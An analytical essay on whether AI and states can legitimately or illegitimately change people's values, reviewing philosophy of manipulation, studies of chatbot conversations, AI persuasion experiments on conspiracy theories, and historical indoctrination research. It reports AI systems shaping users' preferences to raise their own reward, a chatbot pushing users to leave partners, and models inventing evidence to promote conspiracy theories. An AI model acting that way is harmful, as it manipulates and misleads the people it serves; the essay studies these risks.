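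Every child needs some upbringing, but it doesn't follow that the state's is as legitimate as any other. Noggle answers a similar argument for nudges by pointing out that passengers in a crowded subway carriage cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door. Parents cannot help shaping their children's values either, but they can avoid punishing questions and hiding books. A girl whose parents teach her honesty by habit, explain it as she grows up and let her meet people who disagree can examine the value later and reject it. Many religious and patriotic upbringings fall somewhere between such an upbringing and indoctrination.

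### Whose preferences should count

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* proposes judging how legitimate a value change is by how far the person determines it herself. A woman who seeks out arguments about animal suffering has more say over how her values change than one whose news feed adapts to keep her scrolling. Self-determination comes in degrees, so the proposal can handle mixed cases. However, it does not settle how much say a person needs for a change to be legitimate, or how much she has when a persuader chose the arguments she finds.

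Ammann also thinks that preventing legitimate change can harm people. Suppose an AI assistant learns a man's values when he is twenty and then filters out everything that might unsettle them. It never lies to him or pressures him, and at fifty he is content. But he has missed every argument, and perhaps every friendship, that could have changed his mind. Less deliberately, an assistant that measures family life in hours spent at home might lead him to care about the hours and stop noticing how he spends them.

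Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) formulated the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function scores each outcome, in this case by how much a person wants it. Most alignment work assumes this function is fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The AI can then raise its score by giving people what they want or by making them want what it can easily provide.

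Suppose a woman scores living near her family at 8 and a job abroad at 2. After months of influence from an AI, she would score living near her family at 3 and the job at 10. If her later preferences count, the AI should change her mind and help her move abroad, because 10 is higher than 8. If her earlier preferences count, it should leave her alone. Most people would probably choose the second answer.

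Suppose a slaveholder scores keeping his slaves at 8 and freeing them at 2. If he listened to the people he had enslaved, he would score keeping them at 3 and freeing them at 10. If his earlier preferences count, the AI should protect him from hearing those people. The numbers are the same in both stories, so no rule that uses only the scores can reject the woman's change and approve the slaveholder's. A rule that does both would also have to consider how each change came about, or which values are better.

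A more cautious rule would allow an AI to influence someone only if the person would prefer the result both before and after the change. It would protect the woman but also leave the slaveholder as he was. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. They found that every definition either tended to cause undesirable influence or was too cautious, and concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

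Kanwal and Tran want developers to regulate how AI affects people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated into them. These aims are sensible, but they depend on workable accounts of endorsement and manipulation. Kanwal and Tran also cite scholarship on how unequal power between the sexes and between races has shaped people's preferences about work and obedience. The preferences people had before encountering AI may therefore already reflect someone else's control, so they should not automatically take priority.

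### Coding real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, needed a distinction that a computer could apply. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain then worked. Claude models screened and rated the conversations so that nobody had to read users' chats.

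The researchers usually could not tell what a user's real values were. They therefore measured the potential for distortion, which for value judgements meant the degree to which a user handed moral judgement over to the AI. They used four levels:

- None: the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives.
- Mild: she occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say, though it may subtly influence her.
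- Moderate: she regularly relies on it to decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person.
- Severe: she systematically leaves moral judgement to it, for example by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for value distortion. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 of them. In the moderate and severe cases, users most often wanted a judgment about someone in their lives, and they rarely objected to the answer. In some conversations, Claude confidently called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

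Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted inconsistently with their own values in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose standards had changed along with her verdict would have nothing to regret, just as Beth had no complaint. False beliefs are easier to detect because a rater can compare them with the facts even if the user still believes them, as most of these users did.

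In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users' approval at the time is therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation risks distortion, though some of these users may have been glad to let someone else decide.

The ratings are also less precise than they may appear. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

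The coding rules measure dependence on the AI, not whether its moral advice is good. Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI could disempower a user even by replacing her judgement with a wiser one. But an AI can persuade people without asking them to defer to it. If it argued skilfully for one side and left the final decision to the user, the raters might well code the conversation as mild.

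### True facts that someone else selected

An AI system could change people's values without stating anything false. Suppose a government runs a news assistant and wants citizens to care less about refugees. The assistant accurately reports every crime a refugee commits and never mentions how rare such crimes are. One reader checks several stories, finds them all true, and over the years stops thinking the country owes refugees anything.

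The assistant has not pressured her or bypassed her reasoning. Massimo Renzo, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons. The method here works partly because she reasons carefully. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that someone can be fully autonomous while being manipulated. If so, a citizen can think independently and still have been steered.

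The trickery account explains part of what went wrong, since the reader probably overestimates how often refugees commit crimes. But selective information can influence her without giving her false beliefs. An assistant could tell her the correct crime rate once and then spend years telling her victims' stories. She would know the numbers, but her attention would stay where the government wants it. Selection alone cannot be what makes this wrong, because anyone who informs others has to leave things out. As Noggle notes, even nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste.

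The historical test gives a better answer. If the reader saw the government's instructions and the stories it had left out, she would probably reject the way her attitude had formed. A shopper who learned why the labels were there would probably not mind. Susser and colleagues would judge the cases similarly, since the government hides its purpose and exploits the reader's tendency to judge how common something is by how often she hears about it.

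Both accounts depend on facts about the source that the reader cannot find in the stories. Because she is open to evidence, an honest report would let her correct her values, but a slanted selection of stories can corrupt them. Experiments can measure how much true but misleading facts influence people, and whether accurate claims have an advantage when people hear both sides, but this reader hears only one side. To find out what the assistant omits, she needs another source that the government does not control.

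## Whether people move more easily toward truth than toward falsehood

If people changed their minds mainly for good reasons, being open to argument would protect them from manipulation. Critics who argued only as skillfully as propagandists would still win more often when they were right. In 2026, two research teams measured the size of this truth advantage for factual claims by having AI systems argue for both true and false conclusions.

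### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people judge what they hear much better than most commentators believe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued from evolution that communication lasts only if speakers and listeners both benefit on average. If listening had usually harmed people, they would have evolved to stop, much as animals that live in caves can lose their sight. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans accept far more information from others, and Mercier argues that this is safe only because they check it.

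Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, describes how people check what they are told. They compare a message with what they already believe, trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning, and judge the arguments. Good arguments can change people's minds a great deal. When researchers give people a trick question in logic or mathematics, most get it wrong and feel sure they are right, yet they switch quite easily once someone shows them why they are wrong.

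Mercier accepts that people believe some false things. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a page about his book *Not Born Yesterday*, attributes false confessions, wild rumours and quack medicine to bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. He thinks people today more often make the mistake of rejecting what is true. Parents who distrust vaccines, for example, have heard the accurate account and dismissed it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that others have exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

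Stubbornness alone doesn't support the plasticity argument. Testing new claims against existing beliefs leads people to resist propaganda, but it also leads a slaveholder to resist abolitionist arguments. In the earlier toy model, reducing change in both directions doesn't by itself raise the long-run share of good values. The argument works only if people resist bad reasons more than good ones, and the laboratory evidence Mercier mentions for this comes from questions with provable answers.

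On the opposing view, people respond to whatever sounds like evidence, because they can't check it during a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's attitudes, and that counting only the accurate claims gave a worse prediction. Inaccuracy itself does not seem to help persuasion, since in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) a change that made an AI's claims slightly less accurate did not make the AI significantly more persuasive.

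### The same AI arguing for and against

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the two views in four studies with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part, so that everyone's belief had room to rise or fall. They then exchanged messages with an AI model for several minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the studies they let it invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

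Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 point in favour of truth to 4 points in favour of falsehood, so any average truth advantage in this setting was small. The ordinary GPT-4o in Study 2 performed similarly, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

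Participants in Study 1 also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, said it told them more they hadn't heard before, and found it less adversarial. One likely reason is that they already half believed the theories, so an AI that argued against the theories was contradicting them. An AI that is allowed to invent evidence can also always offer something new.

Large shifts in belief were more common toward truth than toward falsehood, a difference the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Many people came to think a false theory might be true, while a smaller number gave up a theory almost completely. Large shifts matter for moral correction, which sometimes requires a person to abandon a view rather than just doubt it.

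False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the misleading conversation, participants read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, and then a new AI with the full transcript rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief in Study 1 fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This drop reflects both the counter-evidence and learning that the source was dishonest. The correction also came within minutes, before anyone had formed other beliefs based on the false one.

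In Study 4, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points when any of four newer models argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the asymmetry depends on who imposes the penalties. In a country where people can lose their jobs for doubting the official story, the same caution could favour that story.

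### What happened when the AI had to be accurate

Study 3 used the ordinary GPT-4o again but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them.

The smaller effect had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which pulled down the average. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory and belief rose by a little under 8 points, about two thirds of what the same model achieved when it was free to lie.

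An AI can therefore mislead people quite well while saying mostly true things. In the quarter of Study 2 conversations with the most accurate claims, those promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points. This supports the earlier worry about the government news assistant that reports only true stories.

GPT-5.2, one of the newer models in Study 4, did not need this instruction. When asked to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in most conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Developers can evidently build a preference for truth into a model, but those three companies had not built in one strong enough to keep their models from promoting conspiracy theories.

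### Why the conversations work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what makes AI conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs. They recruited people who firmly believed a conspiracy theory, rating their belief at about 81 out of 100 on average, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the AI had to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned arguments, the reduction shrank to 3.8 points.

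None of the experiment's other changes made a detectable difference. The AI was about as persuasive when it told participants beforehand that it wanted to change their minds, when it presented the exchange as a debate, when it aimed only to inform, and when it wrote half as much. A single message tailored to the participant kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or length may still matter somewhat.

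These results count against the idea that people cling to their beliefs whatever the evidence, so they partly support Mercier. But the AI in *Just the Facts* argued only against conspiracy theories, so the experiment can't show whether facts worked because they were true. Together with the studies in which invented evidence worked about as well, it suggests that people look for evidence but often can't tell whether it is real.

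Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. In 91% of these conversations, its first message acknowledged the participant's feelings or asked them to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. These appeals were not associated with larger changes in belief. This is weak evidence against MacAskill's view that empathy improves moral beliefs, because the victims' suffering is relevant to how people ought to treat one another but not to who planned the attacks.

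### When listeners can tell the difference

People's ability to tell a good argument from a bad one may depend on what they already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and recorded their confidence in each answer. An AI adviser then argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it.

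When participants were unsure, truth had no advantage. In the first experiment, the AI persuaded them 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. True answers did better when participants were confident and the AI had no track record yet. In these cases, across the first two experiments, the AI changed people's minds 84% of the time towards a true answer and 57% towards a false one, perhaps because someone who knows a little physics can use it to test a bad explanation.

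A later experiment compared AI with human advisers on questions that participants felt confident about. Human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and of false answers 33% of the time, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The AI's lead looked larger for false answers, but the experiment was too small to establish that the advantage of true answers over false ones differed between humans and AI. Human advisers were least persuasive, at 26%, when they argued for a false answer they had earlier rejected themselves. If people tend to be poor at arguing for what they disbelieve, a controller who replaces human propagandists with AI would remove a limitation that used to favour the truth.

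Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In one experiment, the AI was either right or wrong four times in a row, and then argued against a correct answer that the participant felt very sure of. If participants had seen the correct answer after each earlier question, the AI that had always been wrong talked them out of their answer 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it succeeded 48% of the time, no less often than the AI that had always been right.

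A controller could also use a good record to mislead people. With feedback, the AI that had been right four times persuaded 67% of participants to accept its false fifth answer. A controller could do the same by keeping its assistant accurate about medicine, travel and tax, where users will discover errors, while slanting its answers on politics, where they may never notice.

### From facts to values

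A conspiracy theory is a belief about facts, so an AI can answer it with evidence. For example, it can explain to someone who fears chemical trails from aircraft how water vapour condenses behind a jet engine. The woman who cares about caged hens can look up how they live, but she can't look up how much their suffering should weigh against cheap eggs. If a persuader convinces her that it should weigh nothing, there is no false claim to rebut.

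Correction seems weaker when there are fewer facts to draw on. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. An AI that argued against participants' conspiracy theories lowered belief by about 7 points in each case, compared with participants who discussed something unrelated. The comparable drop in *Just the Facts*, which dealt mostly with older theories, was about 13 points. Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives, so the AI relied more on urging people not to draw conclusions too early. More was known in the Kirk case and the effect was much the same, so a lack of facts may not explain the whole gap. A critic who can't prove a moral view wrong might still make someone less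 certain of it by urging caution, as the AI did in the Trump case.

The usual reply is that many moral views rest on factual claims. For centuries, hatred of Jews has drawn on a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of finance, and someone who stops believing the theory loses one reason for the hatred. People can also change beliefs that are central to their identity. In *Just the Facts*, people who said a conspiracy theory they believed was very or extremely important to their view of the world still lowered their belief in it by about 8 points.

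This reply is right about some values, but it holds only if people give up the value when they give up the belief. An antisemite may have adopted the theory because he already hated Jews, and he can find another to replace it. None of these experiments tested whether people's values changed after their factual beliefs did. The Kirk experiment came closest, because it measured support for political violence. The AI conversation did not change that support, but it was already so low that it could hardly have fallen. If good values rest partly on facts, false or slanted information can also weaken them, as happened to the news assistant's reader.

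Some moral arguments need no new facts. An abolitionist who asks a slaveholder to imagine his own child being sold points out a conflict between two of the slaveholder's views, much as a logic teacher points out a contradiction. Everyone who follows a logical proof reaches the same answer, but the slaveholder could resolve his conflict either by freeing his slaves or by deciding that only his own family matters. The Hong Kong chatbot described earlier moved moral verdicts towards both strictness and leniency, at least immediately after the conversation. Researchers would have to settle which verdicts were right before they could say which of those movements was towards the truth, so nobody has measured a truth advantage for values.

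### Who delivers the correction

In each of these experiments, someone independent of the persuader helped participants reach the truth. Costello and colleagues wrote the instruction to be accurate and arranged for a second AI to expose the first. Jones and colleagues chose which participants would see the right answers, and they point out that people may never get such feedback on political and personal matters. A controller would decide whether to write the instruction, whether to allow the second AI, and who may publish the answers.

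The toy model gives a rough idea of how much this matters if we assume, generously, that changes of value follow the 16-to-7 ratio that Costello and colleagues found for very large changes of belief. If people heard both sides equally often, their values would be good about 70% of the time in the long run. If they heard the controller's bad case three times as often as the critics' good one, the figure would fall to 43%. With the same imbalance but no truth advantage, it would be 25%.

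Critics may also silence themselves. Mercier writes that people with first-hand evidence of wrongdoing by their employer or government usually keep quiet, because they fear for their jobs and, in some places, their lives.

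## What state indoctrination achieved before AI

The record of state indoctrination is the best evidence on whether outside influence can change values deeply and lastingly. Governments have had years to influence people, and some have punished anyone who offered another opinion. The AI in a persuasion experiment has only a few minutes with each participant, who then goes back to friends, newspapers and other opinions.

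Indoctrination is the sustained teaching of values by an authority that shuts out rival views. Ordinary education also teaches values but lets pupils question them and hear rival views. Propaganda is any messaging meant to win people over to the sender's cause, and it can compete openly with rivals, as election posters do. Censorship removes messages and teaches nothing by itself. Dictatorships usually combine all of these with police and prisons, which makes it hard to tell what changed people's minds. The most useful studies therefore compare people who led similar lives but received different messages from the state.

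### Children who grew up under the Nazis

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, half a century after the Nazi regime fell. About 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7, including how they would feel about a Jewish neighbour and whether Jews should have equal rights. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they scored 6 or 7 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

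About 4% of the sample met this definition. Among people born in the 1930s the share was about 10%, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or 1940s. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, the 1930s group was 5.8 percentage points above everyone else. Part of that gap exists because Germans born after the war are generally less antisemitic. When Voigtländer and Voth compared the group only with other people born before 1950, the gap was 3.9 points.

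This evidence comes much closer to showing a change in values than anything in the chatbot experiments. The hostility covered marriage, neighbours and legal rights, and it lasted fifty years in a country that officially condemned it. But about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites by this definition. Across all seven questions, people born in that decade averaged only 0.35 points higher than everyone else, whose average was 3.15. Nazi rule seems to have enlarged a fanatical minority and made the rest slightly more antisemitic.

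Birth decades are also a crude way to isolate the effect of schools, because the same children lived through bombing, defeat and occupation. Someone born in 1939 had barely started school when the regime collapsed, whereas people born in the 1920s had years of Nazi teaching. Yet men born in the 1920s were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and died in the war. Two findings support this explanation: women born in the 1920s do include more committed antisemites, and fewer men of that age survived in places where antisemitic activity had been strong.

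The results also varied by place. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme had stood for parliament. Being born in the 1930s raised a person's chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4.3 percentage points in districts where those parties had won no votes, and by an estimated 8.3 points where they had won 10% of the vote. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head made no detectable difference. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and the Hitler Youth caused most of the effect. They may well be right, but they infer this by elimination, because every town had Nazi schools and none could serve as a comparison.

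Once the teaching stopped, fewer than half as many children in the next group became committed antisemites. But in the towns where indoctrination had worked best, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more antisemitic than the old election results would predict. Parents evidently passed some of what the regime taught to their children without help from the state.

### Radio, which worked on people who already agreed

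Nazi propaganda also reached adults. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places that happened to have radio access with places that did not. While the democratic government controlled the news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. The Nazis took over broadcasting in early 1933, and an earlier version of the paper estimated that one month of Nazi radio fully undid the effect of the earlier broadcasts. Views that changed so quickly were probably not settled values.

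Under the Nazi dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. These effects were strongest where antisemitism had historically been strong. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts lowered support for antisemitic policies in places where antisemitism had been weak.

These results concern what adults did in the 1930s. Voigtländer and Voth, who found no effect of radio, measured what people who had been children then believed sixty or seventy years later, so the two findings need not conflict. Radio may have changed behaviour without changing many values. A man who had always hated his Jewish neighbour could learn from the radio that the police would now welcome a denunciation, and then act on his hatred because it had become safe and even profitable to do so. A listener who liked his Jewish neighbour would learn mainly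 that the government was lying about people he knew.

### A new politics textbook in China

Chinese provinces introduced a rewritten politics textbook for students entering high school in different years between 2004 and 2010. The Education Ministry had said the wider reform should form "a correct worldview" in students. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had used the old book and some the new one.

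Because provinces switched textbooks in different years, researchers can separate the effect of the new book from other changes. Suppose that in a province that had just switched, trust in officials was 5 points higher among the first students to use the new book than among those in the year above. If the difference between the same year groups was 1 point in a province that had not switched, researchers would attribute the other 4 points to the new book. Any other explanation would require something else that happened in each province just when its textbook changed and affected students one year apart differently.

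Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were warier of free markets. These shifts were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not rise, so the book had not made them more trusting overall. Cantoni and colleagues also estimated, for each question, the share of students who came to accept the official view among those who would otherwise have rejected it, and the median across questions was 8%.

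The government did not get everything it wanted. It hoped to build a stronger and more inclusive national identity, but any change was too small to distinguish from chance. It also wanted students to care more about the environment, but their concern may have fallen. Students of the new book were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their suspicion of markets, but they were about as politically active as other students.

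Only 18.6% of the students invited to the online survey answered it. The researchers then gave a paper version to 446 students who had not, and 347 completed it. The estimated effects had the same direction as in the online survey for eight of the twelve groups of attitudes and behaviour. A larger limitation is that the state wrote both textbooks. The comparison measures what one revision added to years of official teaching, so it probably understates the effect of the teaching as a whole. Most of the questions also concerned opinions and beliefs about how China's government works, not what students thought mattered most in life.

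These students knew that the Communist Party had shaped their textbooks, and they could find other views online. The book influenced them anyway, and Cantoni and colleagues found no sign that it had less influence on those who followed foreign media.

### When students could read the forbidden news

If censorship sustains people's belief in official views, lifting it should weaken that belief. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested this on university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang randomly assigned nearly 1,500 students who were not already bypassing censorship either to receive 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet or to continue as before.

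Free access to the uncensored internet had very little effect on its own. Nearly half of the students never used it. Fewer than 5% of those who got access without further encouragement used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

Other students got access and four months of encouragement. They received newsletters about foreign news sites, then took quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They earned $2.50 for each correct answer. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. In surveys, students who had started reading rated the government's economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower on a ten-point scale and reported about 21% less trust in the government. They were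 more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest. At the end, about 23% of them paid to keep their access.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept students away from foreign news, since a few dollars would hardly have overcome it. They think students had underestimated how valuable the news would be to them. A government can therefore censor incompletely and still keep most people uninformed, as long as few of them look for uncensored news. Those who do look may not spread much of what they learn. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

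The experiment also shows that the effects of state indoctrination can be shallow. These students had years of political education, yet reading a foreign newspaper for a few minutes a week made them noticeably more critical of the government. Their earlier views seem to have depended on lacking information. Hatred learned in childhood probably depends less on facts that a newspaper can correct, and the older Germans kept theirs through decades of free press.

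### East Germans after reunification

East Germany was communist for about forty years, then abruptly became part of a capitalist democracy. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used this change to study how long the old system's influence would last. It drew on surveys that asked people in both halves of the country whether the state or private individuals and organisations should be responsible for the financial security of families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people in need of care.

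In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say the state should be responsible for people's financial security. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would disappear in 20 to 40 years.

In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added answers from 2017 and found that the convergence had slowed sharply. On care for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points and had closed by only 1.5 points in the previous fifteen years. At that pace, it would take another 98 years to close. On support for the unemployed, East and West Germans were on course to agree by about 2025. These projections are uncertain because most of the recent changes were too small to distinguish from zero, but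 the early forecast was clearly too optimistic for most questions.

The way the gap closed also changed. Between 1997 and 2002, individual East Germans moved towards Western views. After 2002 their views stopped shifting on average, and the remaining convergence came mainly from younger people replacing older ones. Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those with parents from the East wanted more from the state than those with parents from the West, wherever they themselves lived.

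Communist teaching does not explain all of this. East Germans had also lived with state jobs and pensions, and many lost their work after 1990. When Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for regional unemployment, the gap shrank but did not vanish. NBER's summary of the original research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, lists indoctrination in schools as one possible cause. Some historians and economists think the two regions already differed before the country split, although this would not easily explain why the gap grew with time spent under communism.

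East Germans brought down their regime with mass protests in 1989, but for decades afterwards they still believed that the state should look after people. Whatever mixture of schooling and experience produced that belief, it did not make them loyal to the rulers who had promoted it. A controller who wants lasting power needs people to hold values that favour his own rule, and these are harder to instil than support for state welfare.

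### Prisoners and thought reform

In the early 1950s, Chinese communists tried to convert adults directly through a method they called thought reform. It combined confession, group criticism and long hours of political study, and in prisons it often began with exhaustion and chains.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described Chinese thought reform in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), after interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through it and reached Hong Kong. A Western prisoner typically faced interrogators at night and hostile cellmates by day, all demanding that he confess to spying. After he broke down, his captors treated him more kindly and rewarded him for denouncing his old life in the language they had taught him. Nearly everyone confessed to something. Many were confused after their release, and some had come to admire parts of what they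 had seen, but only a few still spoke as converts.

The Chinese interviewees are weaker evidence because they had fled. People truly won over by thought reform would have stayed in China, where Lifton could not interview them. This matters less for the Westerners, since the government usually expelled them after their release, whatever they believed.

During the Korean War, Chinese officers ran a milder programme for captured American soldiers. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed men on their release and reported the results in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The captors separated leaders from their men, planted informers and held back letters from home, so that prisoners could not support one another. They asked for small concessions first, such as copying out a harmless statement, and then for larger ones. Many prisoners signed peace petitions or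 informed on others, but few became communists. After the war, more than 4,000 Americans went home and 21 refused, though most of the 21 later left China.

Schein later argued that a new belief lasts only if the people around the convert support it. A prisoner who half accepted communism in a camp lost that support when he went home. This agrees with the panel studies of ordinary adults, in which changes tied to new friends and institutions lasted better than changes of private attitude. Because the prisoners went home, nobody knows how many would have come to believe what they were reciting if they had spent the next twenty years in a Chinese town, with Chinese colleagues and children in a Chinese school.

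### Assent without belief

A camp commander who judged his programme by counting signatures on peace petitions would have overestimated its success. The economist Timur Kuran calls the source of this error preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it can hide widespread opposition from a government, from outsiders and from the opponents themselves.

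Suppose ten colleagues all privately despise the ruling party. One will criticise it openly whatever happens. Two others will join in once two people have spoken, the next once three have, and so on up to a ninth, who waits for eight. The tenth will never speak. The first critic speaks, nobody follows, and the office looks loyal. But if one of the two who were waiting for two critics becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she speaks too. That makes two critics, so the third colleague joins them, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are openly criticising the party, even though nobody's opinion of it has changed. Kuran used reasoning of this kind to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

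While a regime lasts, people who feign belief make indoctrination look more successful than it is. After it falls, former believers may claim they had secretly doubted, which makes indoctrination look less successful than it was. Germans in 1996 had good reason to hide antisemitism from an interviewer, so Voigtländer and Voth may have undercounted it. If people born in the 1930s were more willing to admit it than those born ten years later, that would explain part of the gap between the two groups.

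Researchers can sometimes measure how much people hide their views. Chen and Yang gave half of their students four harmless statements and a fifth, "I completely trust the central government of China", and asked only how many of the five they agreed with. The other half did the same with just the four harmless statements. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of students who agreed with the fifth statement, without any student revealing her own answer. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government, and 68.9% said so when asked directly. Students were therefore hiding almost nothing on this question in the confidential 2015 survey.

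Cantoni and colleagues had no such test for the textbook. They point out that students' answers varied widely, which would be odd if they were repeating an approved line, and that the textbook's effect was no larger among cautious students than among bold ones. They concede that a textbook might teach people which opinions are acceptable to express, and that this could matter politically even if nobody believed those opinions.

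Kuran thinks public lies can eventually produce private belief, though usually in people other than those who tell them. A mother who doubts the party may keep quiet in front of her son, in case he repeats her words at school. He grows up without hearing her doubts and may have none of his own to hide. A former member of the Hitler Youth, quoted by Voigtländer and Voth, said that children born into Nazism "never had a chance" unless their parents dared to oppose it at home, and few did.

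### The conditions that favoured success

The best-supported finding is that indoctrination works better when it fits existing prejudice. The long-term survey data and the radio data, which two teams analyzed with different methods, both show that Nazi messages worked best where antisemitism was already strong. Both teams studied the same hatred in the same country, so the pattern may not hold for every value. If it does, a controller could strengthen people's existing values more easily than instill new ones, which would still endanger any minority that people already hold in contempt.

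Youth probably made indoctrination more effective, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts, but the historical record does not isolate its effect. The Germans who were children under the Nazis kept their prejudice, while the adult prisoners in China and Korea mostly shed their new beliefs. But the prisoners were taught for only months or a few years and then left the country. In East Germany the effect was strongest among older people, who had lived longest under communism, which suggests that duration may matter as much as age. Nobody has compared children and adults who received the same teaching for the same number of years.

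How much a monopoly matters depends on what a regime wants to preserve. Support for a party or government can shift soon after the news people receive changes, as it did in Germany in 1933, when the Nazis took over the radio, and among the Beijing students who started reading foreign news. The textbook, however, worked without a complete monopoly. Hatred of Jews and reliance on the state lasted for decades after the regimes lost their monopoly, at least in people who had already acquired them, but in 1945 the Nazis lost the ability to indoctrinate the next generation. To keep a population's values where he put them, a ruler or his successors would have to control the schools the whole time, and few regimes before AI did that for even one lifetime.

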